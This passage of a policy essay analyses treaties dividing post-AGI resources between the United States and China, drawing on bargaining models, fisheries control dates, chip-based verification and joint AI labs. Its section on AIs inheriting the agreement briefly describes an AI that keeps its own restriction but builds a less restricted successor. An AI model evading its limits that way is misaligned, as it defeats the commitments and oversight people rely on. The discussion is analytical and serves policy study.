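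A side that is already ahead may prefer to wait. Suppose that the United States has an 80% chance today and will have either 70% or 90% next year. A deal today would give the United States 5,789 units and China 4,211, while waiting is worth about 6,091 to the United States and 3,759 to China. Because China loses more from the delay than the United States gains, China could offer about 300 to 450 extra units for an immediate signature and leave both sides better off. Forethought concludes from this kind of reasoning that both should sign early whatever the odds.

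### Racing towards the signing date

Even an early deal can reward racing before it is signed. The shares below are not in Forethought's paper, but they follow from its assumptions. One column shows an equal split of the surplus units, and the other shows the Nash bargaining solution, which compares gains in utility instead of units.

| American chance of winning | Surplus as a share of the total | US units if they split the surplus equally | US units under Nash's solution |
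|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 60% | 97% | 5,106 | about 5,940 |
| 80% | 84% | 5,789 | about 7,850 |
| 90% | 60% | 6,989 | about 8,850 |
| 99% | 8.8% | 9,560 | about 9,850 |

If the two sides split the surplus equally, raising the American chance from 50% to 90% before signing adds almost 2,000 units to the American share. Going from 50% to 60% adds only 106 of those units, while going from 80% to 90% adds 1,200. Rivals who are nearly equal would therefore gain little by racing for better terms, which is another reason to sign while they are still nearly equal.

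Nash's solution is less reassuring because it gives each side a share close to its chance of winning, so even a small lead gets a side a larger share. If two governments announced a signing conference for 2029 and expected to bargain this way, they would have good reason to build as fast as they could until then. The extra units that China might offer for an early signature would also reward the United States for being ahead.

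A fixed half-share removes this reward, because nothing either side builds before the signing changes what it gets. But 5,000 units are worth 3.7 in utility, so a side with more than about a 92.5% chance of winning 10,000 would rather race. If the leader expects that rejecting equal shares would lead to a deal based on strength, it does better to refuse much sooner, as soon as it has any lead. The leader would also be more willing to race if extra resources lost value more slowly. If utility rose with the square root of resources, it would prefer a race to half of the total once its chance of winning passed about 70%.

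### Three rules that ignore later strength

Equal shares are one of several rules that would make a settlement threat-independent. Shares could also follow population, or they could follow what each country had on a baseline date. Each rule has losers who would probably refuse to sign:

| Rule | Who would lose | How a party could still try to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every state | Large states and the current leader | Dividing into several states, or bringing in friendly ones |
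| Shares by population | The United States and small rich countries | Annexing territory, or changing who counts as a person |
| Shares frozen at a baseline date | Countries that started late or are growing fast | Arguing for another date or another measure |

Equal shares are simplest when the United States and China are the only parties. If every state joined on the same terms, Iceland would get as much as India, and a country could multiply its share by splitting into several states.

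Dividing by population is easier to defend to most of the world. The United States has about 340 million people and China about 1.4 billion, so the United States would get roughly a fifth of anything the two countries split. If the division covered everyone on Earth, the United States would get about 4%. India would get the largest share, and the United Arab Emirates would get about 0.1%, despite its data centres.

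In Forethought's model, the United States should accept a fifth of future resources rather than race unless its chance of winning is above about 82%, and should accept even 4% unless its chance is above about 65%. An American president seems very unlikely to agree. A government that cares about its rank as well as its resources would be much less willing to accept a small share than the model's logarithmic utility implies.

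Shares frozen at a baseline date would be easier for a leading country to accept, since they preserve its lead, and hardest on countries that expect to catch up. Governments would probably argue over the date, as the superpowers did over a nuclear freeze, and over what to measure. The United States would do well if the treaty counted advanced chips, and China if it counted electricity supply or factories.

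Governments could combine the rules, for example by dividing half of future resources according to population in 2025 and the other half according to compute in 2025. Even very unequal shares would work, as in the arming model.

### Control dates in American fisheries

American fishery managers face a small version of this problem. When a council plans to divide a fishery according to what each boat has caught, every skipper has a reason to catch more before the division. Councils therefore announce a control date, after which catches might not count toward a boat's share.

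The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Control Date for Qualifying Landings History in the Central Gulf of Alaska* (2012) explains the timing of its control date. The regional council wanted to give boats, cooperatives or other groups shares of the permitted catch. The government published the notice on 26 December 2012 and set the control date for 31 December. The fishing year ended that day, so the whole year's catch could count towards those shares, and skippers had too little warning to gain by rushing to catch more fish.

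A control date can also lie in the past. Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Description of Control Dates for PFMC Fisheries* (2024) includes a notice from October 2014 that set the date for one gillnet fishery at 23 June of that year. The notice was meant to discourage speculative fishing while the council discussed new rules, and it advised fishers to keep records of their earlier catches. In the Atlantic, National Marine Fisheries Service's *Control Date for Qualifying Landings History and to Limit Speculative Entry* was meant to discourage both new entrants to squid fishing and speculative investment in it, which is the closer parallel to building a data centre.

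The Alaskan notice describes another problem with a parallel in AI. Boats had to stop fishing for their main catch once the fleet accidentally caught too much of certain protected species, such as halibut. Skippers who took care to avoid halibut caught less of everything, and the fish they left behind went to careless skippers. The council hoped that giving boats or cooperatives their own shares would make it worthwhile to be careful. Fixed shares of future resources might likewise let a government slow down for safety without losing its place in the settlement.

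However, the Alaskan notice did not bind the council to its date, so a skipper who expected the council to relent still had a reason to fish. Fishers also have a government above them that can enforce the division, but the United States and China do not.

For compute, the two governments could announce on the same day that capacity built from then on would not count towards their shares. They would need an agreed record of what each already had. Both would want to declare their data centres, because hidden ones would add nothing to their shares, but they would also be tempted to exaggerate, as Britain may have done with its unbuilt warships. Companies could still make money from new data centres, just as fishermen can still sell fish caught after a control date.

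### What would hold the parties to the deal

A side that could take everything would be tempted to break the treaty, and Forethought's numbers give a rough idea of how strongly. Suppose a country with half of the total tries to seize the rest, and ends up with 10,000 units if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. It should try only if its chance of success is above about 92.5%. So enforcement doesn't need to be perfect, as long as each side has a reasonable chance of stopping the other.

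Unequal shares are less stable. If the treaty gave one side 6,989 units and the other 3,011, the side with less would find an attempt worthwhile at odds of about 87%. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, reaches a similar result with a different model, in which two states cooperate until one catches the other cheating, after which cooperation ends for good. The deal holds only if the value of future cooperation exceeds what a state can gain by cheating before its rival notices.

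For example, suppose cooperation is worth 1 a year in total, a state that cheats gains 20 a year until its rival notices, and each state loses 0.5 a year once cooperation has ended. Both states discount the future by 10% a year. Fearon's formula then implies that an equal deal can survive if cheating is noticed within six months. If one state gets only a fifth of the benefits, it has less to lose, so its rival has to notice its cheating within about four months.

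Forethought suggests the two sides could grow in step and keep to an agreed ratio, with each ready to retaliate against small violations. This requires each side to see what the other is building, and it fails if a single violation could be decisive. The 1972 treaty on missile defence reduced that risk by leaving both superpowers open to retaliation. But the technology that gives a decisive advantage in AI may be much easier to hide than a missile shield.

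Balanced growth also does not require either side to build less. Both could double their compute every year and keep the same ratio. Fixing the ratio would prevent a race for larger shares, but not one in which each side adds capacity in case the other breaks the agreement.

### The race before expiry

Governments may be more willing to sign a treaty that expires. Forethought suggests dividing only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, and holding new talks towards the end of that period. The parties would then commit to less while they still understood little about the resources they were dividing.

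The drawback is that the party that is stronger when the treaty expires would get better terms in the new one. Both sides would know this from the beginning, so they might start to race well before then. The original treaty could then collapse early, since a side that fell behind would have little reason to wait for worse terms.

One remedy would be to keep the old shares in force until both parties agreed to change them. The treaty could also provide that nothing built during its term would count in later talks, as the Antarctic Treaty does for territorial claims. These clauses would move the disagreement point from what each side could win in a fight to what it already had under the treaty. They would work only if a side that had become much stronger still obeyed them.

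### Promises enforced by AI and by chips

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not destroy them if it gained overwhelming power. Patell and Guest identify two obstacles that would also affect a treaty on shares. A country's power may grow so much that penalties that look severe today become trivial to it, and the people in charge may change or become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

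To be credible, a promise needs a penalty that falls only on a government that breaks it. Paying a large sum in advance would not prove good intentions, because an aggressive government would also pay it to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable, and would then take everything. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control. It could use them remotely as long as it kept its promise, and the host could seize or destroy them if it did not.

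The deposit would have to be enormous. In Forethought's example, a side that was certain it could seize its rival's 5,000 units would gain from doing so unless it forfeited at least 5,000 of its own. The attacker might also retake the deposited chips by force, though the host could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack on anyone.

AI could let governments make stronger commitments than they can now. Forethought suggests that each side could hand the power to retaliate to an AI that would respond in proportion to any violation, even when its government would prefer to back down. The two sides could also build a joint military force run by AI and bound to the treaty. Each side would have to check that the other's AI, or the shared one, worked as promised. Patell and Guest emphasise that this is hard, partly because anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply retrain it to drop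 its restrictions.

Special chips could make some of this checking easier. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors its work. The processor could confirm, for example, that a model was trained with less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing how the model works. Trying to open the case would erase its secret keys and could disable the chip.

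The same device could enforce rules as well as check them. It could require several governments to approve each large training run, and chips could stop working unless they received an update every few months. The country with the best model could also let a rival run that model on the rival's own chips, but not copy or modify it. That would give the weaker side a benefit that the stronger side could not later withdraw.

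The chips' cases would have to resist attack by a major state, and every party would have to trust the factories that made them. Petrie and Aarne's group expects some version to be feasible, but warns that early versions may be less secure. The chips could help governments compare their compute with an agreed baseline. Governments would learn much less from them about a rival's factories, weapons or older chips that lack the device.

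### Owning the AI together

A joint project could reduce the need to check on a rival's AI. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two governments merge two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a single lab with more compute than any other. The lab would build one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The countries would also split the computing power for running the model roughly equally, because a country with far fewer chips would gain little from having the same AI.

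Goldstein and Salib prefer a joint lab to a simple promise to share models, since a country could hand over an inferior model and secretly keep a better one. They also think disarmament would give up too much, because AI should bring large gains in medicine, science and wealth. A joint lab would let both countries have those gains without either dominating the other.

Equal computing power would give each country a fixed share of one important resource, regardless of the threats either could make. But in 2026 the United States was using export policy to try to restrict even the chips that Chinese companies could rent, so it would have to give up much of its advantage for the plan to work. The lab would also have to remain the best in the world, and either country might take its discoveries home to a secret project. If both kept such projects as insurance, much of the race would continue.

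A joint AI would also need a rule for whose goals to favour. The value handshake uses fixed weights, such as 60-40, but Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that fixed weights can be wasteful when the partners have different beliefs. In their example, a robot divides a cake between two people, Alice and Bob. Half a cake is worth 20 to each, a whole cake 30 and none 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, while Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

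If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27. Both would choose this bet beforehand, even though neither cares about the colour. If they were only 60% sure of their predictions about the colour, the bet would be worth 18 to each, and they would do better to split the cake. More generally, the best joint agent gradually gives more weight to the partner whose predictions turn out better.

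Critch and Russell apply their result to treaties and joint ventures between states. Applying it to a settlement after AGI creates two problems. The partner whose predictions fail may be left with very little, which gives it a strong reason to quit. If the bet depended on which country's industry grew faster, both would also be rewarded for building. The partners would have to bet on questions that neither could influence, or keep their shares fixed and give up some of the expected gain.

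### Holding out for better terms

If future cooperation matters a great deal to both sides, a treaty is easier to enforce, because a side that cheats has more to lose. Fearon shows that caring about the future can also make the treaty harder to reach, because even slightly better terms are worth waiting for when they will last a long time.

In his model, two states can choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. Both lose by waiting, but each hopes the other will give in first. In one of his examples, the better deal is worth about 20% more than the worse one, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest outcome, the average wait is a year, and the states agree within a year about 63% of the time. If they discounted the future by only 1% a year, the formula would give an average wait of ten years. A division of space might last far longer than any treaty in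 history, so governments that took it seriously could hold out for a very long time.

Fearon thinks the early Cold War arms race was partly a standoff of this kind. He quotes a June 1955 memo in which John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely. Dulles thought that greater military potential gave the United States its "maximum bargaining power", and he did not want to give it up for little in return. The memo is clearer evidence of a bargaining motive than anything American or Chinese leaders have said about AI. But Matthew Evangelista, another political scientist, thinks most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could get.

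Deadlines can break such a standoff. In the trade talks known as the Kennedy Round, governments made their main concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority ran out. AGI might also work as a deadline, since there is less to gain from a deal once one side has pulled ahead. But nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and the side that expects to be ahead has the least reason to hurry.

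Fearon also expects states not to negotiate seriously over agreements they think nobody could enforce. This could also explain why there are no public talks about dividing the world after AGI. Governments may not believe in AGI, or they may see no point in bargaining over promises that a superintelligence could break.

### Can the parties trust each other to comply?

Some critics expect cheating from the start. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that American courts would make companies obey an AI treaty while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that its members did not. It compares this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. It also argues that China is behind in models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it sped up.

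A treaty on shares would not have to slow American companies, which would make that last advantage smaller. China could still accept its guaranteed share and secretly prepare to take more. The United States could do the same, and Chinese leaders would have at least as much reason to worry as American leaders, because the United States would be ahead.

Past treaties give limited reassurance. Fearon cites research finding that governments usually keep their agreements, but he points out that they mostly sign ones they expect to be able to enforce. A treaty dividing all future resources would be much more ambitious than most of those.

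Patell and Guest reply more usefully that a rival does not need complete trust. It may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, or expect to catch up later. A promise that probably holds for ten years may then be enough to stop an attack. Such a promise would do less to stop a build-up, because a country that expects it to fail after ten years has ten years to prepare.

### Countries outside the deal

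A treaty between the United States and China would divide resources that other countries also have a claim to. It could also worsen the race elsewhere if those countries built compute or weapons to force their way into the talks. Other AI proposals also give the United States and China a leading role. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the two countries to limit AI training and dangerous research.

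The two powers could agree to keep a third of all future resources each and reserve the last third for everyone else. If Forethought's model is roughly right, the leader would prefer even this generous split to a race unless its chance of winning were above about 88%. But other countries would have to trust the two strongest states to hand over that third after becoming much stronger still.

More parties might also make an agreement easier to reach. Fearon notes that if one state holds out, the others may go ahead without it. France and Germany threatened to do this when Britain resisted during talks on the European single market in the 1980s. Smaller countries could use the same threat against each other, but not against the United States or China, whose participation any global settlement would need.

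### AIs that inherit the agreement

Even if today's governments kept their word, the AIs that replaced or advised them might not. Patell and Guest discuss an AI that refuses to help attack other countries but helps to build a more capable successor without that restriction. To prevent this, each AI would have to refuse to build a successor unless the successor had the same restrictions, and nobody knows how to make AI do this reliably.

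Small risks would add up over generations. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing the commitment on intact, the commitment would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations and less than an 8% chance of surviving fifty. In the arming model, if fixed shares had a 60% chance of holding, 40% of the original incentive to build would remain.

A commitment that no later AI could change would also be dangerous. Developers need to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, and someone could use the same technique to lock in a dictator's orders. Even an obedient AI might invent something for peaceful use that people later turned into a weapon. The parties could inspect each new generation together and keep enough independent strength to respond if one failed. That would be safer than relying on the first AI to bind all the others, but it would mean keeping some of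 the capacity that the treaty was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Deciding too early

Forethought worries most that its proposal would lead people to make permanent decisions before they understood them. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Many people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers for almost nothing, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A government could make a similar mistake with resources in space, whose uses nobody can yet foresee.

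Forethought suggests several safeguards, mostly for private deals. A deal could require the parties to prove that they understood the terms, or could cover only part of their future resources. The parties could also agree in advance on a future AI that would cancel the deal if it found that someone had badly misjudged the deal from the start. Forethought would begin with a few of the most promising deals, though it considers a treaty between great powers the hardest to achieve.

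Safeguards against mistakes in a treaty can also make it less effective at preventing a race. If countries could reopen terms they had misunderstood, one that had pulled ahead would have a strong incentive to claim a misunderstanding, and the other side would expect this. Limiting how much the treaty covered would also protect against mistakes, but if fixed shares applied to only a tenth of future resources, the parties could still compete for better terms on the other nine tenths.

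Waiting is also risky because one side may gain a lead and no longer want equal shares. Governments could start with distant resources in space, where they could more easily correct a mistake before anyone had built anything. Such an agreement, like the Antarctic Treaty, would be easier to sign, but it would not settle who controls the data centres, power stations and factories that countries are building now.
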